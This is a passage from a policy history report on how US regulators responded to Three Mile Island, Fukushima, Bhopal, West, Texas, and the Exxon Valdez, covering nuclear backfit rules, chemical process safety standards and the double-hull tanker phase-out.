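The training rule took the longest. GAO's *Problems and Delays Overshadow NRC's Initial Success in Improving Reactor Operators' Capabilities* (1982) concluded that the interim steps taken in the first two years had made plants safer in the short term but, as its title indicates, was more critical of what followed. A law of January 1983 required the NRC to issue regulations or other guidance on training. The NRC chose to issue a policy statement that relied on an accreditation programme run by the industry's own safety institute. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that this did not satisfy the law because the statement was not binding. The NRC published a training rule in April 1993, fourteen years after the accident.

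### Keeping count

In a July 1985 report, GAO reviewed how the NRC and the utilities were carrying out the plan and recommended that the NRC give Congress a one-time account of progress on each of the 176 items (GAO, 1985). The NRC delivered it eighteen months later, on 23 January 1987.

In a March 1989 letter, a subcommittee of the House of Representatives (1989) complained to the NRC's chairman that, by the agency's own admission, the plan was still incomplete after nearly ten years. It called many of the unfinished changes important. People could disagree about how bad this was, because a single late modification could make a plant count as incomplete, and utilities had taken only months to make the cheap changes to procedures, which dealt directly with the mistakes of 1979.

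### The argument over backfits

The action plan consisted largely of backfits, which are changes the NRC requires at plants it has already licensed. Backfits were expensive because a utility had to design each one for its own reactor, often while the NRC was revising the requirement, and lost income whenever the work kept the reactor shut. The industry argued that so many demands were also a hazard, because they took up the time of the engineers and operators who ran the plants. This argument was partly self-interested, but after surveying utilities in 1981, senior NRC managers also worried that the pace of new requirements might be harming safety. That year the agency set up a committee to screen requirements meant for many plants at once.

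The NRC had a backfitting rule dating from 1970, but its staff had seldom applied it formally. In September 1985 the commission adopted a much stricter one. Before ordering a backfit, the staff now had to show that it would substantially increase the protection of the public and that this increase justified the cost. Exceptions included changes needed to bring a plant into line with existing rules.

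The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the 1985 rule in court, and in August 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down all of it. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and the judges held that the agency may not consider cost when deciding what that minimum is. It may weigh costs only when it requires more. The court thought the 1985 wording did not clearly separate these two cases. The NRC reissued the rule in June 1988 with an explicit exception for adequate protection, and the same court upheld that version in 1989.

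Since then, NRC staff have had to do a cost-benefit analysis of a proposed change unless the agency decides that adequate protection requires the change. The analysis takes time and may not support the change. Supporters see this rule as a reasonable check on a regulator that might otherwise keep adding requirements of little value. Critics reply that because a severe accident is so improbable, its estimated cost looks small when averaged over many years, and measures against it tend to fail the analysis.

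### Fukushima

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led quickly to international conventions but to few changes at American reactors, which had a very different design. The next accident to cause a comparable effort by the NRC was at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Three reactors melted down there after an earthquake on 11 March 2011 cut off the plant's outside electricity and a tsunami flooded its backup generators.

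An NRC task force made twelve main recommendations in July 2011. On 12 March 2012, a year and a day after the Fukushima accident, the commission issued three orders. The first required every plant to have portable pumps, generators and plans for keeping its fuel cool if it lost all normal power. The second required reactors of the types used at Fukushima to have reliable vents, so that operators could relieve pressure in the containment structure around the reactor. The third required instruments to show the water level in the pools that hold used fuel, because nobody at Fukushima had known for certain whether those pools were still full. Most of this work was due by the end of 2016, though the NRC replaced the vent order in 2013 with a more demanding one that had later deadlines.

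The NRC took longer to issue its first binding orders after Fukushima than after Three Mile Island in 1979, when it took only weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1979 accident happened at an American plant, similar reactors were still running, and the first fixes were mostly procedures. The 2012 orders also had to comply with the backfit rule. The NRC justified the first two as necessary for adequate protection and gave the third a special exemption, so none had to pass the rule's cost test.

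The permanent rule took far longer, nearly eight and a half years from the accident. The NRC proposed it in November 2015, and its staff sent the commissioners a final draft in December 2016. The commissioners did not vote until January 2019, and the NRC published the rule on 9 August 2019. Most plants had bought the equipment long before then, so for them the rule mainly made existing orders permanent.

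The commissioners had dropped several proposals in the meantime. The staff had recommended filters on the containment vents, to catch radioactive material before it reached the air. The commissioners declined to order them in 2013 and asked for a rulemaking, which they ended in 2015. That year they also removed a proposed requirement for guidelines on managing an accident after the core has begun to melt, and left the guidelines to a voluntary industry programme. In both cases the estimated gain in safety was too small to meet the backfit standard.

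The change in 2019 was the most disputed. After Fukushima, the NRC had told utilities to recalculate the floods and earthquakes their sites might face, and at many plants the new estimates were worse than those the reactors were designed for. The NRC staff's draft rule would have required plants to protect their emergency equipment against these recalculated hazards. Three of the five commissioners removed that requirement, arguing that the NRC could deal with such hazards plant by plant. The other two objected that this removed the rule's most direct response to the Fukushima disaster.

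## Bhopal and US chemical process safety rules

After Three Mile Island, the NRC could send instructions within days because it licensed every reactor. No federal agency licensed chemical plants, so when gas from a pesticide factory killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, in December 1984, Congress and the agencies had to create most of the American response from scratch. A law on public information followed in 22 months, but of the two main rules on preventing accidents, the first took more than seven years and the second more than eleven. Companies then had several more years to comply.

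| Date | Step | Time since Bhopal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 October 1986 | Community right-to-know law | 22 months |
| 15 November 1990 | Clean Air Act Amendments | Just under 6 years |
| 24 February 1992 | OSHA's process safety standard | 7 years 2 months |
| 20 June 1996 | EPA's risk management rule | 11 years 6 months |
| 26 May 1997 | Last hazard analyses due under OSHA's standard | 12 years 5 months |
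| January 1998 | Chemical Safety Board starts work | 13 years 1 month |
| 21 June 1999 | Compliance date for EPA's rule | 14 years 6 months |
| 21 February 2020 | Chemical Safety Board's accident-reporting rule | 35 years 2 months |

### A leak abroad and a leak at home

On 3 December 1984 Union Carbide's plant at Bhopal released a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas used to make pesticides. American officials put the deaths at more than 2,000, and later estimates are several times higher. OSHA immediately investigated the American companies that made or used the gas. *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) reports that OSHA's standards dealt mainly with routine exposure to chemicals. They did not cover the precautions needed to prevent a large release, so OSHA had to rely on employers' general safety duty for those.

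Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 that plant leaked other chemicals, including a pesticide ingredient, and injured 135 people. Nobody died, but the leak made it harder to treat Bhopal as a problem of badly run factories in poor countries.

Four months later the House of Representatives voted 212 to 211 for an amendment requiring companies to publicly report their emissions of carcinogens and other very hazardous chemicals. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental Disasters as Risk Regulation Catalysts*, examined this vote and fourteen others that followed five environmental disasters. On average, House members were less likely to support these measures than other environmental ones, although liberal members from the Northeast tended to become more supportive. Kahn points out that sponsors may save their most aggressive proposals for the period after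 a disaster, which could explain the lower support. Only one of the fifteen votes concerned Bhopal, but its one-vote margin suggests that even a disaster on this scale did not make the reporting requirement inevitable.

### Why disclosure came first

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act became law on 17 October 1986. It required EPA to list extremely hazardous substances and set a threshold quantity for each. If a site held more than the threshold, the state and the local community had to plan for an emergency there. A House amendment became the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of what each plant emits, and companies had to submit their first reports by July 1988. The law's duties were binding, but they did not require any company to make its plant safer.

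Disclosure was easier to legislate than prevention. Congress was already renewing Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, and could attach the new law to that bill. EPA had started a voluntary community planning programme in 1985, so some of the administrative arrangements already existed. A company can also report how much of a chemical it stores or emits without anyone first agreeing on how to run the plant. A prevention rule has to suit refineries, pesticide factories and water treatment works, and in 1986 no federal agency had drafted one.

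Some officials also thought disclosure could help prevent accidents. EPA wrote in the preamble to its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996) that regulatory requirements "by themselves, will not guarantee safety". It expected people who knew about a local hazard to press the company to reduce it. This is plausible, but the emissions inventory was an odd response to Bhopal because it mostly records routine pollution. The law's emergency-planning provisions dealt more directly with accidents.

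### Phillips and the OSHA standard

After the Institute leak, OSHA ran a special inspection programme at a small group of chemical plants. It concluded that inspectors needed to examine a plant's management as well as its equipment. It also found that a standard specifying equipment in detail could "freeze technology" and discourage companies from doing better. The programme's report recommended standards that would require companies to manage hazards systematically but let them choose the engineering.

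Industry groups were also working on process safety. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded a centre for process safety in 1985, and Organization Resources Counselors, an industry consulting group, wrote recommendations that OSHA later drew on. The American Petroleum Institute published a recommended practice in 1990. Nearly five years after Bhopal, OSHA had most of the material for a rule but had not proposed one.

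In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 24 people and injured 132, by OSHA's count. On 5 July 1990 another explosion, at an Arco plant in nearby Channelview, killed 17. OSHA published its proposed process safety rule twelve days later, on 17 July.

Sources differ on which accidents led to the OSHA rule. Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* attributed OSHA's effort to the Phillips explosion in Pasadena. A companion article, *Proposed OSHA Safety Regs Target Process Plant Procedures*, listed more causes, including Bhopal and a 1984 gas explosion in Mexico City. OSHA's own account starts with Bhopal and Institute. These accounts are compatible if the earlier accidents produced the ideas and Phillips made OSHA turn them into a rule. The timing fits this explanation, since OSHA published no proposal in the five years before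 Phillips and then published one less than nine months after it. OSHA probably could not have moved so fast without the inspections and the industry's drafts. The Channelview explosion came too late to prompt the proposal, though it must have made the proposal harder to oppose.

Phillips also affected the rule's content. A contractor had been working near the source of the release, so OSHA commissioned a study of contract labour in the petrochemical industry from the John Gray Institute at Lamar University. When the study was ready in September 1991, OSHA reopened the public record for a month to take comments on it. By then the agency had held hearings in Washington and, at a union's request, in Houston, and had collected almost 4,000 pages of testimony.

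In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 15 November 1990, Congress gave OSHA twelve months to issue a process safety standard and listed fourteen things it must contain, many of which were already in OSHA's proposal. OSHA published the final rule on 24 February 1992, about three months late. This was 87 months after Bhopal and 28 months after the Phillips explosion. The lag from Bhopal is close to the 93 months that OSHA's significant standards took on average, counted from the start of public work.

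The standard probably met less resistance because it was familiar. Many plants already followed much of it, according to Oil & Gas Journal, and the main changes were more record-keeping and the prospect of fines. OSHA still had to delay four of the standard's paragraphs after publication, including those on contractors and on managing changes to a plant, according to its *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals*.

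### What a process hazard analysis is

The standard centres on the process hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a plant could release dangerous chemicals. The company first assembles written information on the chemicals, the equipment and the safe limits for temperature, pressure and flow. A team then works through the process. The text of the standard, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2002), requires the team to include someone who knows that particular process and someone who knows the method of analysis.

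The company can choose among several methods. In the simplest, the team asks a series of "what if" questions or uses a checklist. In a hazard and operability study, the team considers how each section of the plant could depart from normal operation, such as by having too much flow, no flow or flow in the wrong direction. For each departure, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards would stop it. At Bhopal, water got into a storage tank and set off a violent reaction. A team studying that tank should have asked what would happen if water entered it, and whether the cooling and gas-cleaning systems would work if it did. A fault tree starts with an accident and traces back the combinations of failures that could produce it.

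Whatever method it uses, the team must consider earlier incidents at the plant, human error, the location of buildings and what would happen if safeguards failed. It must update the analysis at least every five years.

OSHA phased in the analyses because large companies had many processes and a limited number of people who could analyse them. Each employer had to rank its processes by factors such as the size of the hazard, the number of workers exposed, and the plant's age and history. It then had to complete at least 25 percent of its first analyses by 26 May 1994, 50 percent by May 1995, 75 percent by May 1996 and all of them by 26 May 1997. Analyses done since May 1987 also counted if they were good enough.

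The schedule applied only to the analyses. An employer had to resolve the team's recommendations promptly, write a timetable for any changes and finish them "as soon as possible", but the standard set no final date. A plant could therefore meet the 1997 deadline with changes still to make.

### EPA's rule for the neighbours

OSHA's authority covers workers, so Congress made EPA responsible for protecting people outside the plant. As soon as it was enacted, the 1990 law placed a general duty on companies handling extremely hazardous substances to prevent accidental releases. It also required EPA to write detailed regulations by 15 November 1993.

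EPA published its proposal on 20 October 1993, less than four weeks before the final rule was due. It did not finish the list of regulated chemicals until the following January. The proposal drew about 770 written comments. EPA responded in March 1995 with a revised approach, which drew more than 280 additional comments. The final rule appeared on 20 June 1996, 31 months after the deadline.

EPA's prevention requirements for the most hazardous processes were the same as OSHA's, so the delay had more to do with what EPA added. Companies had to model a worst-case release, work out who could be in its path, and submit a risk management plan that the public could see. Commenters also wanted lighter requirements for simple sites, and EPA created three tiers. The lowest tier was for processes with no recent accident affecting the surrounding area and no member of the public within reach of a worst-case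 release.

Companies with chemicals already on the list had until 21 June 1999 to comply. In August 1999, Congress restricted publication of the worst-case scenarios, which EPA had hoped neighbours would use, because of fears that terrorists would use them to choose targets.

### The Chemical Safety Board

The 1990 law also created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board. Congress modelled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, according to The Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026). The board investigates the underlying causes of accidents, even when no one broke a rule, and makes non-binding recommendations.

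The board did not begin work until January 1998, more than seven years after the statute created it. In 1995 the Clinton administration decided not to fund it and left investigations to OSHA and EPA. Congress funded it in late 1997.

The law also required the board to issue a regulation making companies report accidents to it. The board didn't, and learned of accidents from the news and from reports to other agencies. In 2009 it asked for public comments on a possible rule but went no further. Advocacy groups sued, and in February 2019 a federal judge gave the board twelve months to issue the rule. It published the rule on 21 February 2020, 29 years after Congress required it. Companies now have eight hours to report a release that kills or seriously injures someone or does substantial property damage. They can do so by phone, so technical difficulty can't explain much of the delay. The law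 had set no deadline for this rule, and the board was small and thought its existing sources were good enough.

The board still has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million. President Trump proposed abolishing it in 2026, as he had in his first term, arguing that it duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA. Congress had rejected the earlier attempts.

### West, Texas, and a second cycle

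On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser warehouse in West, Texas, detonated ammonium nitrate, killing 15 people, most of them firefighters and other emergency responders. President Barack Obama ordered a review of chemical safety rules on 1 August, 106 days later. EPA could amend its existing rule without Congress this time, but it did not propose amendments until 14 March 2016. It published the final version on 13 January 2017, 45 months after the explosion and a week before Donald Trump took office.

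The 2017 amendments required some companies to consider safer chemicals or processes, look for the root causes of accidents, and hire outside auditors after an accident. They also called for emergency exercises and more public information. The amendments were only loosely connected to the West disaster. The warehouse there was largely outside EPA's programme because ammonium nitrate was not on EPA's list, according to *EPA Releases Final RMP Amendments*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The amendments did not add it to the list. In May 2016 federal investigators had also announced that the fire was arson, a finding others have disputed.

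On 28 February 2017, trade associations asked EPA to reconsider its Risk Management Program amendments. EPA agreed on 13 March and suspended the amendments for 90 days, according to its *Final Amendments to the Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*. In June it delayed them until February 2019. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the longer delay in August 2018, because the Clean Air Act allows EPA to suspend a rule for only three months while reconsidering it.

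The court's decision put the amendments into effect, but companies did not have to carry out most of the prevention measures until March 2021, and EPA repealed those measures before then. It signed the repeal on 20 November 2019, a week before explosions at the TPC Group chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas, and published it on 19 December.

In January 2021 President Joe Biden ordered another review, and EPA published a new rule on 11 March 2024. It restored many of the 2017 measures and went further in places, such as by requiring some refineries and chemical plants to adopt safer technology where practicable as well as study it. Companies had three years to meet most of the new requirements and four to update their plans, according to ArentFox Schiff's *EPA Finalizes Changes to the Clean Air Act's Risk Management Program*. The main compliance date is 10 May 2027, 14 years after West, which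 is about as long as it took to get from Bhopal to full compliance with the first rule.

Many of the 2024 measures may not survive until that date. EPA announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the rule, in what Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* calls "a near-complete reversal". The agency published its proposal on 24 February 2026 and took comments until 11 May, after an extension. The same month, a chemical storage tank failed in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people, as Ludwig (2026) reported in *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*. In autumn 2026 the Office of Management and Budget still listed the rollback as a proposal, so the 2024 rule remains in force.

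Since 2017, the direction of EPA's rule has followed presidential elections much more closely than accidents. Long compliance periods have made this easier, because a new administration can repeal a requirement before companies have spent much on it. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), EPA asked companies whether they had already spent anything to comply with the 2024 rule.

### The arguments over the newer rules

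Companies and trade groups mostly accept the basic programme, which covers about 11,500 sites. They object to the 2017 and 2024 additions, and EPA has adopted many of their reasons when repealing those additions.

One objection is cost. EPA estimates that its 2026 proposal would save $235 million to $240 million a year. About two thirds of the gross savings would come from no longer requiring companies to install safer technology. Industry also argues that engineers who know the plant should make these decisions, and that a change that reduces one hazard can create another. Supporters of the 2024 rule answer that it required installation only at certain sites. EPA's *Fact Sheet* lists these as refineries that use hydrofluoric acid in a particular process, and refineries and chemical plants that are within a mile of another such plant or have had an accident since their last hazard analysis.

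In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019), EPA argued that accidents are concentrated at a minority of sites, and that enforcing the existing rules there would work better than imposing new duties on every site. This is a reasonable argument about where to spend effort. But enforcement usually follows an accident or an inspection, and it cannot reach a site like the one at West if the rules leave out its most dangerous chemical.

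The two sides also disagree about the evidence. EPA now says that accidents have declined and that it has no specific data showing that the added requirements would reduce them further. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024) justified the same requirements on the grounds that serious accidents continued to occur. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* (2026), by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the rollback, counts over 2,800 reported incidents at covered sites since 2004, with 113 deaths. Accidents may have declined and still be too frequent. EPA's demand for data is also hard to meet, because most of the disputed requirements have never applied long enough to produce any. The Chemical Safety Board, whose investigations are probably the best evidence available, called the proposed rollback "a significant step backwards".

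Companies worry that detailed public information would help someone planning an attack. To limit this risk, the 2024 rule required companies to share the information only on request, with people who live or work within six miles of a site. EPA now proposes to end that duty and publish a more limited set of facts on its website. Anyone could read them, but people near a site would lose the right to ask the company for more.

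## Exxon Valdez, the Oil Pollution Act and double-hulled tankers

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground on Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled almost 11 million gallons of crude oil. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990, 512 days later. Congress took about four times as long after the Bhopal disaster to order federal rules on preventing chemical accidents. The Act immediately made shipowners liable for much larger sums, but it gave them until 2015, almost 26 years after the grounding, to retire the last tankers without complete double hulls.

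### Fourteen years of deadlock

Congress had been considering an oil spill bill since 1975. *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989) is a history of the bill by Walter Jones, the North Carolina Democrat who chaired the House committee on shipping and had sponsored it from the start. The bill would have made spillers pay for damage up to a limit, regardless of fault, and created a fund financed by the oil industry to cover the rest. The House passed some version in five of the seven Congresses before 1989, and the Senate passed its own in 1978 and 1986.

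The two chambers could not agree on whether the federal law should override state laws on oil spills. House sponsors wanted one national system, with a single set of liability limits and a single fund for shippers to pay into. The Senate's 1986 bill left state law alone and put no limit on what a shipowner might owe. The legislation also had other setbacks. In 1980 Congress attached it to a hazardous waste law, then dropped the oil provisions in the final negotiations. The Reagan administration opposed the bill from 1981 until 1984. In 1986 Congress approved a tax to pay for the fund, but it could not start until Congress passed the rest of the bill.

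Earlier spills had not ended the dispute. The Argo Merchant ran aground off Nantucket in December 1976 and leaked an estimated 8.5 million gallons. The House passed a bill nine months later, but the Senate did not pass its version until ten days before the session ended in 1978, too late to reconcile the two. In March 1978 the Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million gallons off Brittany, about six times as much as the Exxon Valdez later spilled. The oil came ashore in France, which may explain why the spill put less pressure on Congress.

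Jones reintroduced the bill on 16 March 1989, eight days before the Exxon Valdez grounding, according to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline by the federal ocean agency NOAA. As with the drug law of 1962, the disaster brought new support for an existing bill.

### From the grounding to the signature

The spill showed how weak existing law was. The main federal cleanup fund held $7.3 million in June 1989, while Exxon had already spent over $200 million in Prince William Sound. Within about a day that month, tanker and cargo ship accidents off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and near Houston each spilled between 250,000 and 310,000 gallons. The Senate passed its bill in August, and the House passed its own in November by 375 votes to 5.

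Then the bill stalled again. Crow (1990) reported in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* that members of the two chambers did not meet to negotiate a common text until 25 April 1990. They disagreed about state law, joining an international liability scheme, and requiring double hulls. Oil lobbyists thought the delay would give them time to win changes, but there were more accidents. The American Trader ran over its own anchor off California in February and spilled over 400,000 gallons, and in June the Mega Borg caught fire in the Gulf of Mexico and released 5.1 million.

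The negotiators reached a deal on 26 July. The Senate approved it by 99 votes to 0 on 2 August and the House by 360 to 0 the next day, according to EPA's *Oil Spill Bill* (1990). States kept the right to impose unlimited liability, a defeat for the oil and shipping companies. Congress also refused to join the international scheme, which the Bush administration had supported, because it would have overridden stricter American laws.

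In *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, Moorman and Stone attribute the unanimous votes to the Exxon Valdez and the three spills of June 1989. The contribution of the 1990 spills is less clear because formal talks had resumed before the Mega Borg fire, but those spills at least made further delay look bad for the industry.

### Liability first

The new liability rules applied to any spill after the day of signing. The owner or operator of a leaking ship had to pay for cleanup and for a long list of damages, including lost earnings and harm to wildlife, even if no one had been careless. The only complete defences were an act of God, an act of war, or the fault of an unconnected third party.

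For tankers, the liability limit rose from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's internal volume), with a minimum of $10 million for those above 3,000 gross tons. The limit for a tanker of 50,000 gross tons went from $7.5 million to $60 million. The U.S. Congress' *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (1990) removed the limit entirely if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule.

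The fund could pay up to $1 billion for one spill when costs exceeded the owner's liability or nobody knew who was responsible. Its money came from an existing tax of five cents a barrel. These parts of the Act could work quickly because they changed who would pay and required no new equipment.

### How a double hull works

A single-hulled tanker has one layer of steel between the oil and the sea. A double-hulled tanker has a second layer inside the first, with a gap of a few feet between them that holds air or seawater used as ballast. If a rock or another ship breaks only the outer layer, the oil stays behind the inner one. A double bottom gives a tanker this protection when it runs aground, but it also needs double sides to be protected in a collision from the side.

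PWSRCAC, a citizens' council that monitors oil shipping in Prince William Sound, says a double hull reduces the size of a spill after the hull is breached. The Coast Guard estimated that one would have cut the Exxon Valdez spill by up to 60 percent, according to Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*. A double hull doesn't prevent accidents, and a violent accident can break both layers.

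### The schedule

The House had wanted every oil tanker calling at American ports to have a double hull by 2005, according to Maritime Reporter's *Congressional Conferees Near Compromise On Double-Hull Tanker Phase-In* (1990). The Bush administration preferred to retire single-hulled ships at 25 years old, starting in 2000. Congress settled on a schedule that started before 2000 and ended after 2005.

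New ships had to have double hulls almost at once. The requirement covered any tanker ordered after 30 June 1990 or delivered after 1993. Existing tankers could keep trading until they reached a maximum age, which fell over time and depended on their size. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) reprints the full schedule. These are the ages at which a single-hulled ship had to stop operating in American waters, for selected years:

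| From 1 January | 5,000 to 14,999 gross tons | 15,000 to 29,999 gross tons | 30,000 gross tons or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 40 | 40 | 28 |
| 1997 | 38 | 36 | 26 |
| 2000 | 35 | 30 | 23 |
| 2003 | 35 | 27 | 23 |
| 2005 | 25 | 25 | 23 |
| 2010 | No single hulls | No single hulls | No single hulls |

Ships with a double bottom or double sides got five more years at each step, with a final deadline of 1 January 2015. Vessels under 5,000 gross tons also had until 2015.

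A single-hulled tanker of 50,000 gross tons that entered service on 1 July 1977 had to stop trading in July 2000, when it reached that year's age limit of 23. With a double bottom, it could have continued until July 2005. Smaller single-hulled ships of the same age were allowed nearly as much extra time. One of 20,000 gross tons could have traded until January 2004, when the limit for its size class fell to 26, and one of 10,000 gross tons until January 2005.

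The Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Phase-out Requirements for Single Hull Tank Vessels* (2000) barred owners from gaining the extra five years by adding only a double bottom or double sides to an old ship. Such a conversion after August 1990 did not change the ship's retirement date.

The Act itself left a larger gap. Until 2015, it let single-hulled tankers transfer their oil to smaller ships in approved zones more than 60 miles offshore, or unload at a licensed deepwater port, of which there was only one, off Louisiana. The 50,000-ton tanker in the example could therefore have kept delivering oil to the United States after 2000, as long as it stayed away from ordinary ports.

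### The rules that followed

Congress wrote the retirement ages into the statute, so they took effect whether or not the Coast Guard had finished its regulations. Much of the rest of the Act depended on rules that the Coast Guard still had to write.

| Date | Step | Time since the grounding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 August 1990 | Act signed | 17 months |
| 12 August 1992 | Interim design standards for double hulls | 3 years 5 months |
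| 5 February 1993 | Interim rule on response plans | 3 years 10 months |
| 18 August 1993 | Tankers need an approved plan to operate | 4 years 5 months |
| 30 July 1996 | Operating rules for single-hulled ships | 7 years 4 months |
| 31 December 2008 | Salvage and firefighting rule | 19 years 9 months |
| 22 February 2011 | Compliance date for that rule | 21 years 11 months |
| 1 January 2015 | Last ships with only double bottoms or sides must stop | 25 years 9 months |

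Shipbuilders could not wait for the design standards, so the Coast Guard issued non-binding guidance in September 1990 (Maritime Reporter, 1991). In March 1995, it adopted the interim standards as final, with minor changes.

The response plan sets out what the owner will do if the ship loses its entire cargo in bad weather. It has to name someone with authority to start the cleanup and show that private crews and equipment are available. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Vessel Response Plans* (1996) describes how the rule developed. The agency asked for ideas in August 1991, negotiated with 26 organisations in early 1992 and published a proposal that June. It issued the interim rule in February 1993, the month the plans were due, and the final version in January 1996. The Act helped to speed up this rule, because a tanker without an approved plan could not legally carry oil after 18 August 1993, and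 delay by the Coast Guard would have left owners unsure how to stay in business.

The Coast Guard was under no such pressure to protect the sea from single-hulled ships during their remaining years. Congress had given it 12 months to require whatever structural and operational changes to these ships were economically and technically feasible. It issued a rule on emergency equipment in 1994 and one on operations in July 1996, almost five years after the deadline. Between the two rules, it dropped the structural changes it had first proposed, after mostly negative comments. This was a serious failing, because the long phase-out of single-hulled ships made the interim measures more important.

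Of the main rules, those on salvage and firefighting took the longest. General requirements had been in place since February 1993, but the Coast Guard suspended the requirement that the necessary resources be able to reach the nearest port within 24 hours. It published specific response times only on December 31, 2008, eleven years after that rulemaking began, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Coast Guard Finally Sets Oil Vessels' Firefighting Response Times* (2009). Marine Link reported that the Coast Guard later moved the compliance date to February 2011 so that owners would not have to revise their plans twice in a year.

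Congress also told the Coast Guard to require devices that monitor the level or pressure of oil in a ship's tanks, which could alert a crew to a leak. A federal appeals court ruled in December 2000 that the agency had to comply, and it did so in *Tank Level or Pressure Monitoring Devices* (2002). Congress amended the provision in 2004, and *Title 46* of the U.S. Code now provides only that the government "may" set such standards.

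### Did double hulls reduce spills?

Spills in American waters fell soon after the Act, but double hulls can't explain the early improvement. From 1991 to 1995 ships spilled less oil than in earlier five-year periods, and no tanker or barge spilled more than a million gallons. The first compulsory retirements came only in 1995, according to the *Executive Summary* of the National Academies' 1998 assessment. Double-hulled ships made up only 10 percent of the world's tankers in 1994, up from 4 percent in 1990. The assessment credited other changes, including better inspections and the new liability, which had made owners more aware of what a spill could cost them, but it did not estimate how much each contributed. Spillage from tankers had also been declining already.

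Accident records from 2001 to 2008 give a better test of the hulls themselves. In regressions on accidents that the Coast Guard investigated in those years, a double hull reduced the average spill by 62 percent for tankers and by 20 percent for tank barges. The liability problem affects this comparison less because all the ships sailed under the same liability law. But double-hulled ships were generally newer, and their owners may have run them better. The regressions also measure how much oil escaped in an accident, while liability probably did more to reduce the number of accidents.

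Congress required double hulls before regulators had worked out what a good design needed, and some designs worked better than others. In many smaller tankers, each cargo tank ran the full width of the ship, with no wall down the middle. The National Academies committee estimated that these designs would lose about twice as much oil on average as double-hulled ships with divided tanks. Some could also become unstable while loading or unloading. More than half of the double-hulled tankers below 160,000 deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity) had this layout, which complied with the rules of the time.

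### The owners' case for more time

A tanker is expensive and can stay in service for decades, so shipowners had a strong interest in keeping the ships they had. In 1990 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, estimated that adding double bottoms would cost about $30 million per tanker, and $16.6 billion for all the tankers and barges that used American waters. Retiring the ships early instead would have meant losing years of income and ordering many replacements at once.

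The industry also doubted that double hulls were the best use of the money. D. T. Melitz, a technical manager at BP Shipping, argued in a letter that Crow quoted that governments should concentrate on traffic control, navigation equipment and crew training. Aircraft designers, he noted, try to avoid crashes into mountains instead of building planes to survive them. Companies wanted Congress to wait for a National Research Council study of tanker designs. The study later described double hulls as among the best value of 17 designs but "not a cure-all", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC*.

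Melitz's argument supports both better navigation and double hulls, because better navigation reduces the number of accidents and a second hull limits the damage from those that still happen. The National Academies committee estimated that replacing the world's single-hulled fleet with double-hulled ships, and running them for 20 years, would cost about $30 billion more than replacing it with new single-hulled ships, or only roughly 10 cents per barrel of oil. The committee also found that shipyards had enough capacity for the work, although freight rates would have to rise to pay for it.

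The schedule may also have been easier on most international owners than their objections suggested. Few tankers older than 25 had traded to the United States before the Act, and many owners would have scrapped their ships before the legal deadline anyway. The committee thought owners on domestic American routes had stronger grounds to object, because their ships cost much more to build and would generally still be economically useful at their retirement dates. In July 1990 an oil industry spokesman, quoted in the briefing that EPA circulated, said the replacement schedule "certainly can be met", though at some expense.

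### Europe's shorter schedule

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, followed the American law with its own rule, which would have removed the last single-hulled tankers from international trade by 2023. Two accidents persuaded European governments that this was too slow.

In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* caused a severe oil spill off Brittany. On 18 February 2002, 26 months later, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 417/2002* set a faster schedule for phasing out single-hulled tankers. It gave the oldest type until 2007 at the latest and the others until 2015.

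Nine months later the Prestige sank off Galicia, in Spain. It was 26 years old, the same age as the Erika had been. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) on 20 December, about a month after the sinking, and the regulation followed on 22 July 2003. From 21 October 2003, it barred single-hulled tankers from carrying heavy oil to or from EU ports and banned those more than 23 years old, according to the European Parliament's *Double hull or equivalent design requirements for oil tankers*. It also brought the final phase-out dates forward to 2005 and 2010, with exceptions for some ships that had double bottoms or sides.

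The EU cut five years from the end of a schedule it had adopted 17 months earlier. Its main deadline for single hulls fell in the same year as the American one, but came about seven years after the 2003 regulation, while the American deadline came more than 19 years after the 1990 Act. The EU also had an easier task, because shipyards had been building double-hulled tankers for a decade to satisfy the American and IMO rules. Its experience is good evidence that governments can shorten a phase-out once replacements are widely available, but weaker evidence that Congress could have imposed a seven-year schedule in 1990, when only 4 percent of the world's tankers had double hulls.

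## The 2008 financial crisis and the Dodd–Frank Act

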